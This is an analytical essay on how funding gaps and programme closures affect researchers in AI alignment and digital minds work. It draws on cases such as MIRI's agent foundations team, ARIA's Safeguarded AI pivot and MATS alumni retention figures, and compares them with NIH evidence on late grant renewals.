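Lightcone asked its readers for $3 million and had raised just over $2.1 million by 19 January 2025. Habryka had thought that raising less than $2 million would probably mean closing or making very extensive cuts. In 2025, donations almost exactly covered Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million. At the end of that year it appealed again and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

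Few seeded subfields could copy this. Many people use LessWrong every day, and some of them are rich. A dozen researchers working on an obscure alignment problem would have far fewer people to ask for money.

### The return in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding digital minds research. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, including macrostrategy, case by case. He did not mention the rationality community, wild animals or invertebrates. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which part of the organisation would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications. Berger did not think the change was huge in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors.

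The announcement contained no budget or specific grants, and there appears to be no public list of the digital minds grants that followed. Eleos AI started about four months after the withdrawal, which suggests that the subfield had kept going without Good Ventures. In macrostrategy, Coefficient's endorsement of Forethought shows support but is not evidence of a Good Ventures grant.

Moskovitz's later giving may matter more than the announcement. In 2026 he helped fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, although two years earlier he had argued that using an intermediary would not free him from responsibility. This money may reach fewer of the abandoned areas if he can rule out particular recipients.

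### The cost of sixteen months

The withdrawal probably deterred more potential recruits to digital minds research than it drove out existing researchers, since Good Ventures had never made the subfield a focus area. Attrition figures would omit most of this loss because they don't count people who took other jobs in 2024 instead of joining.

Few researchers would have waited 16 months, even if Good Ventures had promised to return. The researcher in the earlier example, with a job offer of $100,000 a year, gains $60,000 overall from a three-year grant. They would lose about $133,000 in salary by waiting 16 months without pay, so they should take the job even if the grant is certain. Nobody had promised that the money would come back, and researchers had to plan as though it would not. The funding gap also lasted longer than the time between the two announcements. If an application made in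 October 2025 took three months to assess, the money would have arrived about 19 months after the withdrawal.

How much the delay mattered depends on how urgent the research was. One reader of Berger's post argued that most questions about digital minds could wait until AI systems matched human abilities, because there would be little AI suffering before then and better tools for answering the questions afterwards. Another thought the claim about suffering was only about 75% likely, and warned that huge numbers of digital minds might exist within two years of AI reaching human level. Good Ventures lost little by focusing elsewhere if the first reader is right, but on the second view the subfield lost time that it may not be able to make up.

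The return also doesn't fully restore researchers' confidence. They have seen the funder decline to fund a subject that its advisers wanted to explore, for reasons that had little to do with anyone's results. Someone deciding whether to leave a secure job for digital minds research could reasonably ask for a longer grant than they would have accepted in early 2024, or for a second donor.

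## What became of fixed-term alignment programmes

Researchers in a fixed-term programme have an end date to plan around, which Good Ventures' grantees lacked in 2024. How well such programmes end depends partly on what one hopes will last. A researcher can keep a career in alignment after their employer closes, and other people can take up a research question that the researcher and employer have both dropped. A professor can also have an excellent career but abandon the question when the grant ends. Judging whether careers, organisations and questions survived therefore requires separate evidence for each.

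Five programmes have a public record good enough to compare. Two were closed or changed rather than simply running out of time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment nonprofits, closed its research team. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research, changed its programme's aims partway through.

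| Programme | Sponsor | Money | Recipients | Term | Plan for afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants of 2015 | Future of Life Institute | About $7 million | 37 teams | Up to three years | Further competitions |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Open Philanthropy | About $7.5 million for the classes of 2019–2022 | Small yearly classes of PhD students | Up to five years each | Possible renewal |
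| Agent foundations team | MIRI | No separate figure | One in-house team | No end date; closed June 2024 | Members to work independently |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US National Science Foundation | $10.9 million | 11 projects | Deadlines in 2023 and 2024 | Unclear |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Several groups of teams | Still running | Open-source tools for others to use |

### The first competition

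In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute used part of it for what Open Philanthropy called the first formal request for proposals in the field, and nearly 300 applicants responded. Under the plan in the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, 37 teams would receive money for up to three years, mostly starting by September 2015. The institute would then spend the remaining $4 million on the areas that turned out most promising.

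Musk capped his contribution to the first round at $6 million and required the institute to pay it out at $2 million a year for three years. A round with many one-year projects would have run short of money in the first year and left later money unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which made room for shorter projects. It also suggested that some applicants spread their budgets over more years to fit Musk's payment schedule, and many agreed.

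Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes many three-year projects with an average budget of around $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. The institute also had to issue each multi-year grant as several one-year grants, which made it harder for grantees to plan hires and get university approval for them.

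After 18 months, the institute's grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought nine others were unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Those 13 projects are about a third of the total. Another eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

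It had also become more worried about applicants who relabel research they would have done anyway as AI safety. Such relabelling complicates any count of who stayed. A professor who was working on software verification in both 2014 and 2024 has stayed on the topic, but the grant may have had nothing to do with it.

About eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding bar until Open Philanthropy added its money. Judging by first-year reports, which the grantees wrote themselves, six of these had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, so the projects nearest the bar were evidently not hopeless.

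The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now lists the programme as completed and puts the first round at $6.5 million, an average of about $176,000 per recipient. The institute held a second competition in 2018, worth about $2 million. The timing suited teams whose three-year grants were ending, but the competition could fund only about ten of them, and teams with one-year grants had already waited two years.

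### Ten recipients, years later

The institute's announcement summarises the projects alphabetically by leader, so the first ten, from Alex Aiken to Benja Fallenstein, are a small sample that does not favour well-known researchers. In the table, a recipient "stayed" if they worked on AI safety, or on the legal and social risks of AI, in 2020 or later. By then even the three-year grants should have been over for more than a year.

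| Recipient | Post in 2015 | Subject of the grant | Work in 2020 or later | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Professor, Stanford | Proofs that AI software is correct | Compilers and parallel computing | No |
| Peter Asaro | Professor, The New School | Legal liability for autonomous systems | Ethics and law of autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor, Duke | Moral judgement in AI | Alignment and collective choice | Yes |
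| Thomas Dietterich | Professor, Oregon State | Acting safely amid "unknown unknowns" | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Yes |
| Stefano Ermon | Professor, Stanford | Reasoning methods with guarantees | Mostly generative models | Partly |
| Seth Baum | Nonprofit researcher | Paths to superintelligence | Risks from advanced AI | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, Berkeley | Human oversight of AI systems | Alignment theory, then government | Yes |
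| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Researcher, Oxford | Priorities within AI safety | AI and existential risk | Yes |
| Owain Evans | Researcher, Oxford | Learning values from imperfect choices | Honesty and misalignment in language models | Yes |
| Benja Fallenstein | Researcher, MIRI | Toy models of aligned systems | Not traced | Unknown |

Three of the five professors stayed on the topic, or four if Ermon counts. He co-wrote *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which describes a popular method of training language models on human preferences, but he mostly researches other subjects. Of the five recipients who were not professors, four stayed and one is unknown. So this sample gives no reason to think that recipients with secure university posts stayed more often.

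Ten people are too few to settle the question. If exactly two of them had left, there would be a 22% chance that neither was a professor, even if holding a professorship made no difference to who left.

The people without professorships probably stayed because they cared about AI safety for its own sake and the field was growing and could hire them. Christiano went to OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (MIRI, 2024). Few alignment researchers who lost a grant could expect so many openings, and the same people might have left if their grants had ended during a funding shortage like the one in 2023.

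Researchers who stayed in the field often changed topics. Evans's grant funded work on algorithms that infer what people value from their inconsistent choices. He later co-wrote *TruthfulQA* (2021), which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Conitzer stayed closer to his original topic. His 2015 proposal drew on social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, and in 2024 he was lead author of a paper arguing that it should guide alignment.

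All ten people in the sample led their projects, so it also misses those most exposed to a loss of funding, the students and postdocs whose pay came from the grants. Successful people are also easier to trace, which is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from Fallenstein's case. An outsider can't tell whether someone has left research for an ordinary job or is still doing alignment work without publishing it.

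Comparing professors with everyone else only roughly separates people who didn't live on the grant from those who did, because some of the others had salaries or stipends too. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts was outside the sample but is a closer example of living on grants. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Together these paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

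AI Impacts continued after both grants ended. Open Philanthropy gave it $364,893 in June 2022, and in 2024 it was an independent group with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that MIRI, an established charity, received and managed its money. The biggest of the 2015 grants, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy at the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute, which was larger than AI Impacts, closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with its university. Many of its former researchers, including Evans, still work on AI risk elsewhere.

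### Fellowships that stop taking new people

The Open Phil AI Fellowship supported PhD students who wanted to make the long-term effects of AI a focus of their research. According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021), it offered up to five years of support, with the possibility of renewal, including tuition and a stipend of $40,000 a year. In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose four fellows from 397 applicants and expected to spend about $1 million on them over five years, or $50,000 per fellow per year.

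The latest class listed in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* is the 2022 class, which received $1.84 million. Fellows who started that year could have support until 2027, so the end of the programme need not have caused a funding cliff for existing fellows. Students who would have applied in 2023 or later lost this source of funding. They had other options, but attrition figures would leave out anyone who never started alignment research, and the same would be true in digital minds research.

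The Future of Life Institute designed its later fellowships in much the same way, with money from Vitalik Buterin. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) introduced the first fellows, eight PhD students and one postdoc, chosen from almost 100 applicants. The students got five years of funding, with extensions possible. The postdoc got three years, but the institute would renew the money each year only if progress was satisfactory.

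The Future of Life Institute has now paused new applications. Its *Fellowships* praises fellows for joining leading institutions. This is encouraging, but it shows only that their careers continued, since a PhD student can join a leading institution and stop working on alignment.

Aidan Gomez is an extreme example from the earlier scheme. Open Philanthropy named him a fellow in 2019, when he was working on how to scale neural networks towards trillions of parameters. He co-founded the AI company Cohere the same year. His career has been very successful by ordinary standards, but he built it mainly on making AI more capable and commercially useful. One fellow can't represent the rest, and Open Philanthropy probably expected some fellows to change direction, since it chose them partly for their academic promise.

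### A team whose sponsor lost hope

MIRI's agent foundations team worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, such as how an agent can trust a more capable successor, or why it might let people correct its goals. One of the 2015 grants had paid for this kind of research at MIRI, including better toy models of agents that accept correction.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, had become increasingly pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group like AI Impacts, with restricted funding and MIRI as its fiscal sponsor, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

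A shortage of money does not explain the decision. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because large donations in 2020 and 2021 had covered its needs. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, within its normal range. MIRI knew the research well and could afford to continue it, so this is one of the better candidates for a programme that ended on its merits. But its leaders objected mainly that the work would take too long, and a donor who expects advanced AI to arrive later could reasonably disagree.

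The disruption to researchers began well before the closure. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Abram Demski, a member of the team, reported on 8 August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. Discussions about the team's future, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time since January. Counting the people who left the field that summer would not capture this lost time, because Demski was still in the field.

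Readers argued about the decision under the LessWrong copy of MIRI's newsletter. One had drafted an open letter against it because they thought this kind of theory should be ready in case AI systems can later help with the research. After talking to the team, they concluded that the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in the work, where it could raise its own money and choose its own agenda. Another reader thought that donors who disliked MIRI's politics might be more willing to fund the team once it was separate.

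A third reader found the decision puzzling because MIRI was campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, and the research it was dropping could use the time a halt would gain. A MIRI staff member replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although he thought it was good on balance that the research existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work.

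The researchers who had left MIRI did not quickly find the new home they had hoped for. Supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of these researchers. They received only relatively small amounts, and a commenter involved in the effort wrote that individuals would probably have to keep applying for grants separately. Independence had given the researchers control of their agendas, but donations had not replaced the funding MIRI had provided.

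The research question has done better than the team. Nisan Stiennon, one of the Future of Life Institute's first Buterin fellows, was already studying agent foundations at Berkeley in 2022. Corrigibility had its own small fund by 2026, though the first round would pay perhaps one or two full-time researchers for a year. Research can continue at that level for a long time without much progress.

### A programme that changed its question

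ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began with three parts. The first was to build mathematical tools for describing a system and proving it safe. The second was to develop AI that could use those tools, and the third was to test them in settings such as energy grids and supply chains. In April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) invited proposals for a machine learning organisation to carry out the second part.

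ARIA abandoned the next stage of that selection in November, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He told colleagues that he would probably choose no one, and ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

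This was a sensible reason to stop. Public money would have gone to a team racing much larger companies towards the same result, and another few weeks of selection would only have wasted more of the applicants' time. Applicants who had nearly finished their proposals still got very little for their work, since the fixed budget protected them from the sponsor running out of money but not from a change of plan.

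The third part changed soon afterwards. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency cancelled a planned second phase of work on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. It let existing first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Contracts to build the mathematical tools did not change.

ARIA honoured its current contracts, but researchers who had counted on a second phase lost their obvious next source of funding. One team, led from the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find uses for the tools. That kind of expertise is hard to transfer to cybersecurity. ARIA opened a new call in 2026 and has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. The programme's total budget was still £59 million, so that figure alone would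 not have revealed the funding cliff.

The programme's aim had also changed. ARIA had originally wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than giving people a general-purpose chat system. It had assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. The new aim is to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs that come with proofs of correctness.

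How much of the original question survives depends on how broadly you define it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* still covers how to model more kinds of systems, state what would make them safe and generate proofs. A mathematician in the first part of the programme could therefore carry on much as before, but someone who joined to work on safe deployment of the most dangerous AI systems would find less to do. ARIA has also moved the programme from a research theme called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, according to the later edition of its *Safeguarded AI*.

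### Money that passed to larger institutions

A government science agency might continue what a private donor has started. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the 2015 grantees, pushed for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to include similar language in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy came away thinking that academics had more influence over such calls than it had expected.

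In 2023 NSF, together with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, launched a programme for research on safe machine learning. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF, 2023) set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and the agency has since archived the call. Eleven projects shared $10.9 million (Cooper, 2024), or nearly $1 million each, which is more than five times the average 2015 grant and enough to employ several students.

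The move to government funding was only partial, because Open Philanthropy gave the agency $5 million to regrant through the programme. If all of that went to the 11 projects, it provided 46% of their funding. An ordinary science agency grant would be good evidence that a research question no longer depended on its first backers, but these grants are much weaker evidence. It is also too early to know whether the students they funded will keep working on the topic.

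OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* are harder to assess. OpenAI launched them in December 2023, offering $10 million for outside research on aligning superhuman AI, including interpretability and ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them. It disbanded its Superalignment team the following May, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

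There appears to be no public account of what the grantees did next, or of whether OpenAI had planned a second round that the team's closure prevented. Interpretability and oversight research was never in much danger, because it already had other funders and large company teams. Researchers in these areas could lose OpenAI's support and still find someone else interested in the same work, but former members of MIRI's team found this much harder.

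OpenAI has since gone back to short programmes for outside researchers. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI launches Safety Fellowship pilot* gives the dates of OpenAI's new fellowship as 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows who face a three-month wait for their next grant would have to apply by early November, less than eight weeks after they start.

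## Who leaves alignment research, and why

A few training programmes check what their alumni do later, and their counts are the closest thing alignment research has to attrition statistics. The programmes collect these counts mainly to evaluate their training, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when a grant ends.

### The 80% figure

The best-known retention figure comes from MATS, which claimed when advertising its summer 2026 programme that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives about 80% for alumni in general, when MATS had trained 446 fellows. The MATS home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, still gave 80% in August 2026, when the total had passed 527. The newest alumni have had little time to leave, and MATS may not have recalculated the figure.

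In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, first described the 80% as people with permanent jobs in AI safety, then added that some were independent researchers living on grants from Coefficient Giving or the Long-Term Future Fund. So the figure counts both a salaried researcher and one with four months of grant money left as still in the field, though the second is much more exposed to a funding cliff. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed.

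MATS's latest analysis uses its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. Of the 123 respondents, 106 appear in a breakdown by cohort. An earlier follow-up, *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, covers fellows who had stayed on for extra months of research. The table also includes two wider counts, one of alumni from nine fellowships and one of people who took an introductory alignment course in 2022.

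| Alumni | Who counts as in the field | Time since the programme | Coverage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, public figure | Works directly in AI safety or security | A year or more | Graduates before 2025; no stated method | 80% |
| MATS, 2025 survey | Works at an AI safety organisation | Up to about two years | 106 respondents; no response rate | 95% (arithmetic) |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Works full-time on AI safety | About five months | 18 of 36 fellows | 61% |
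| Nine fellowships | Compiler's own judgement from profiles | Varies; includes current fellows | 647 people | About 80% |
| Introductory course of 2022 | Works roughly full-time on AI safety | About two years | 342 people, from online traces and a survey | 36% |

The 95% figure deserves little weight. It comes from adding up the cohorts in the survey's table, but the accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50–80% or more. The same table implies that 86 of the 106 respondents were at frontier AI companies, which is hard to believe. About a third of respondents came from the 2025 summer cohort and its extension, so they had only just finished the programme or were still in it. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on what the programme might have achieved.

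### How silence raises the retention rate

If MATS sent the 2025 survey to all of its roughly 446 alumni, about 28% of them answered. The spring 2024 extension shows how much nonresponse can matter. The 2025 table includes only four people from that group, all working at AI safety organisations. The earlier follow-up reached 18 of the group's 36 members. Of those 18, 11 worked full-time on AI safety and another four did some safety-related work. More of them may have found safety jobs in the following year, but four replies are weak evidence that they did.

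Even the 61% is uncertain, because it leaves out half the group. The true share could be anywhere from 31% (11 out of 36), if none of the other 18 fellows worked full-time on AI safety, to 81% (29 out of 36), if all of them did.

The error probably runs in one direction, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys. Suppose a programme has 100 alumni and 60 are still in the field. Half of those 60 reply, but only one in eight of the 40 who left. The programme receives 30 replies from people who stayed and five from people who left, and reports a retention rate of 86%. Put generally,

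reported odds = true odds × (stayers' response rate ÷ leavers' response rate).

If 60% of researchers stayed in the field, the true odds of having stayed are 60 to 40. If stayers are four times as likely as leavers to reply to a survey, the odds among respondents are four times higher, at 6 to 1, and the survey reports that 86% stayed. Dividing the reported odds by the same ratio gives the true rate. For example, if a survey finds that 80% stayed and stayers were twice as likely to reply, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so the true rate is 67%.

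It is unclear whether this applies to the public MATS figure, which may come from looking people up online. That method has a different problem, because leaving out the people the programme cannot find raises the rate, while counting them all as leavers lowers it.

### Why other programmes may keep fewer people

About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. Around 600 reached the final stage and about 120 received offers. According to Kidd, fellows who arrive with research experience do much better on average. In the nine-fellowship count, 15% of MATS fellows had already completed another AI safety fellowship. Many fellows would presumably have stayed in the field without MATS, and Kidd has written that the programme aims more to speed people up than to convert them.

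MATS also supports people for longer than most short courses do. About three quarters of fellows follow the 12-week programme with an extension of six months, or occasionally a year. These fellows can therefore spend nine to fifteen months in funded research, long enough to finish a paper and apply for jobs with a reference from a well-known mentor. A short remote programme offers less of this support, and if it accepts people with only a mild interest in AI safety, more of them will probably leave.

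The 36% from the introductory course is much lower, but it mostly measures recruitment. Only 18 of the 342 students were working on AI safety when they started, and 123 were doing so two years later. The figure doesn't show how many of the original 18 stayed.

An 80% retention rate also probably can't last long across all research fellowships. These programs expect to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Kidd puts the field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, and in the January interview he cited an estimate that it grows by about 25% a year, which would mean 500 to 1,000 additional jobs. Keeping 80% of even 2,000 new fellows would require 1,600 new jobs, or growth of 40–80% in a year.

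The gap is smaller than it looks, because some fellows already have jobs in the field, some go on to another fellowship, and people who leave free up posts. Coefficient's grantmaking also grew far faster than 25% in 2026. Still, anyone planning a new fellowship would be unwise to assume that four out of five of its graduates will find a place in the field.

### Staying in AI safety but leaving the subfield

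Retention in a seeded subfield should be measured by how many researchers still work in that subfield, not how many remain in AI safety. If 40 researchers lose their only funder, for example, 20 might find other money and carry on, 10 join safety teams at AI companies, 6 move to other safety nonprofits and 4 leave AI safety altogether. An alumni survey would show 90% retention in AI safety, but the subfield would have lost half its researchers.

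The careers on the MATS home page show how varied these moves are. Joseph Bloom, the interpretability researcher who once lived on a Manifund grant, now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Thomas Larsen continued his MATS research at MIRI, then founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Johannes Treutlein began a PhD at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024, testing whether its alignment methods hold up. All three would count as retained, but Larsen has moved from technical research into policy and forecasting. MATS chose these stories to attract applicants, so they don't show how common each move is.

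Moves to AI companies are the hardest to classify, because the company decides what its staff work on. By a rough estimate, about 30 of the 647 fellowship alumni (4.5%) were at frontier companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some may do work that helps with safety, while others may be making models more capable. To be useful, an alumni survey would need to cover what problem people work on as well as who employs them.

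### A four-year attempt

*I'm leaving AI alignment* is a first-person account by someone who spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. Paul Christiano, one of the 2015 grantees, made possible nine months of their funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer then applied to the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected them. The writer knew of no other promising funder, and of no alignment organisation that would hire someone to work remotely.

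The researcher had settled on $5,000 a month, which sounds like a lot to a student but is low for a software or machine learning job. A freelancer in their position had to use that money to cover social insurance, time off for accounts and taxes, and periods without a grant.

This researcher left after their funding ran out, and their post calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. According to the post, the funding ran out because their results were not obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue funding them, and because they had not built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for them to the two funds. They say that everyone treated them well and that only they should have acted differently. They also urge other researchers to stay.

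In this case, unlike that of the Cambridge student whose FTX grant never arrived, the funders had at least looked at the person's work or application. That isn't enough to conclude that the researcher left because of poor fit. The researcher had funding for nine of roughly 48 months, and someone who must earn a living elsewhere has less time to produce the results that win grants. Working remotely probably also made it harder to meet the people whose opinion counted. A longer first grant might have led to a career in alignment research, or it might only have delayed the researcher's departure. One account isn't enough to tell which, especially when its author is so reluctant to blame anyone else.

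The 2025 MATS survey gives some support to the point about relationships. When asked how the programme had helped them, 24 respondents mentioned professional connections, 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor, and 32 mentioned better research or technical skills. The researcher lacked such connections and references. The comparison would be more convincing if anyone had asked the same question of alumni who failed to find work.

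### Other reasons for leaving

A founder of Apollo Research described the problem from an employer's side in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). During a hiring round, the founder saw far more people who met a reasonable standard than Apollo could hire. Some had been through MATS and were struggling to find full-time work. The founder guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them, but had no solid method for this estimate and admitted to being biased in favour of new organisations, having just started one.

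The usual fallback was independent research, which the founder thought suited only a few people for a limited time. Almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk, and many people work better in a team. In the founder's experience, women were less willing than men to work independently.

Junior researchers who lack mentors may leave alignment research with the impression that they weren't good enough. The founder argued that many good mentors had jobs at large AI companies, with high pay, good colleagues and plenty of computing power, and so had little reason to spend time on newcomers. Kidd gave a similar account in 2026, saying that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them and that he believed one at Anthropic had 18. Employers therefore want people who need little supervision and can soon manage others, a standard that junior researchers may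 not meet because nobody has trained them.

The two accounts differ on whether money was short. In 2023 the founder blamed a lack of both funding and mentors, which fits the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage of money that year. By 2026 Kidd was hearing from hiring managers who had money but could not find people who met their standards. The outcome for a newcomer may look much the same in either year, but a larger grant budget would have helped far more in 2023.

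Small grants make all of these problems worse. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) calculated that the median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund and $239,000 at Open Philanthropy. At $5,000 a month, the Long-Term Future Fund's median grant would last less than four months, and its average grant of $38,000 would last nearly eight. BlueDot's average grant in 2026 would last almost a year at the same rate, although $5,000 buys less than it did in 2019.

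Cohort figures from the 2025 survey of MATS alumni imply that about 77% of respondents in cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 had received funding after the programme, but only 25% in cohorts 7.0 to 8.1. The newer group had had less time to apply, and may have been more likely to go straight into jobs. The drop also coincides with 2025, when the Long-Term Future Fund pulled back from small grants. The published results don't include how long the grants lasted or how much research time people spent looking for money, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

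### Offers too large to match

Pay at AI companies can draw people away even while their grants are running. In January 2026, Kidd thought a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company might earn about $350,000 a year. He guessed that many mid-level safety staff earned over a million, though he had no private data. He believed that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, paid over $300,000 for most roles. He put the pay of research scientists at FAR.AI at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, a figure that may be out of date.

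In the earlier example, waiting six months for a grant cost a researcher $50,000 in lost pay. With an outside offer of $350,000, it would cost $175,000. But someone on an $80,000 grant who turns down that offer is already giving up $270,000 a year. Most people unwilling to give up that much would leave even without a funding gap, so losing their funding mainly makes them leave sooner. A gap probably changes more decisions among researchers whose alternative is an ordinary technical job, because the salary is close enough to their grant that a few months without pay can determine whether they stay.

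Comparing the date a researcher left with the date their grant ended would help show whether a funding gap caused the departure. A researcher who accepts a company job with eight months of grant left has probably not left because of a funding gap. One who is refused a renewal and takes the first available job three months later may well have, though the reason for the refusal also matters. Any alumni survey could easily ask leavers whether they would have stayed for another two years on the same pay, though people's memories of their motives are unreliable.

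### The missing comparison

No study appears to have linked the loss of a grant to departure from alignment research. The alumni counts don't compare people whose funding ended with similar people whose funding continued, and personal accounts can't supply that comparison.

MATS could at least measure its own effect by following the 120 people who received offers for summer 2026, and the roughly 480 who reached the last stage of selection without one, for two years. The programme has scored applications from many of the 480, and following them would show how many capable applicants stay in the field without MATS. The groups would still differ, because mentors choose the people they think most promising. Choosing fellows at random from the applicants, which Kidd has discussed as a hypothetical, would remove that difference but turn away some of the strongest. Either comparison would measure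 the benefit of a fellowship, but losing a grant halfway through a project could have quite different effects.

The Long-Term Future Fund's old records may be a better place to look. Because the fund raised its threshold in July 2023, a renewal application that scored 2.7 would normally have succeeded in June and failed in August. Someone with access to the scores could compare what the two groups of applicants were doing in 2025. The job market also changed over those months, and there may be only a few dozen such people, but the same fund would have judged the two groups' work to be of roughly equal quality.

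## Measured effects of funding gaps in other sciences

In biomedicine, economists can compare people whose funding stopped with similar people whose funding continued, a comparison missing from alignment research. They can do this because the NIH renews some grants on time and others weeks or months late, and many American universities share records of everyone those grants pay.

### Late renewals at the NIH

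The R01 is the NIH grant that usually allows a biomedical scientist to run an independent laboratory. It lasts four or five years, and scientists typically apply for renewal one to two years before it ends. Funding gaps still occur, for example when Congress has not passed a budget, because the NIH may delay renewals until it knows how much it can spend.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) studied these gaps using UMETRICS, a database of payments from research grants, with records from 31 universities. Tham called a grant interrupted if its renewal came more than 30 days after the old money ended. A little over 20% of the renewals in the sample were interrupted, some for more than 300 days. The NIH eventually renewed every grant in the comparison.

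Labs normally spend less in the last year of a grant, so a simple before-and-after comparison would blame the gap for a fall that happens anyway. Tham used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the uninterrupted labs from the change in the interrupted ones:

effect = (interrupted after − interrupted before) − (uninterrupted after − uninterrupted before).

If spending fell from 100 to 30 in the interrupted labs and from 100 to 80 in the others, the estimated effect would be −70 + 20 = −50. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the gap. That would be wrong if the NIH tended to delay funding to weaker scientists, but the interrupted group had not been falling behind in publications beforehand.

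| | Labs with one R01 | Labs with several R01s |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals compared | 356, of which 72 interrupted | 693, of which 165 interrupted |
| Median number of people paid | 4 | 8 |
| Median direct spending per month | $17,100 | $40,200 |
| Effect on total spending | 52% lower over 16 months | Roughly none |
| Effect on people paid, month after expiry | 87% fewer | 22% fewer |
| Effect on publications | None detected | None detected |

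At its lowest point, spending in interrupted labs with one R01 was 96% below that of the uninterrupted labs. Their spending caught up about nine months after the grant expired. The difference first appeared three months before expiry, probably because labs that heard early about their renewal could start spending the new money up to 90 days early.

Labs with several grants are larger and probably better established, so the extra grants may not explain the whole difference between the columns, but they are the most obvious reason these labs could keep paying people. The extra grants also came from the NIH, so they protected a lab against one late decision but would have done little if the NIH had stopped funding its subject. An alignment group with two overlapping grants from Coefficient Giving would have similar protection against a slow renewal, even though its concentration index would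 be 1.

Junior staff were affected longest. A year after the grant expired, postdocs in interrupted labs with one R01 were 13 percentage points less likely to be on any grant's payroll than those in uninterrupted labs. The difference was 6 points for graduate students and 5 for research staff, and Tham reports no lasting difference for faculty. Some of the people not on a grant's payroll may have been paid from other university funds, which the database does not record.

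A university administrator told Tham that internal money was easier to get for essentials such as live animals than for staff. Graduate students could teach or find a new mentor, but postdocs would have to find another job. Even an employer with money to spare may therefore cover an experiment's supplies during a funding gap but not the salaries of the people running it.

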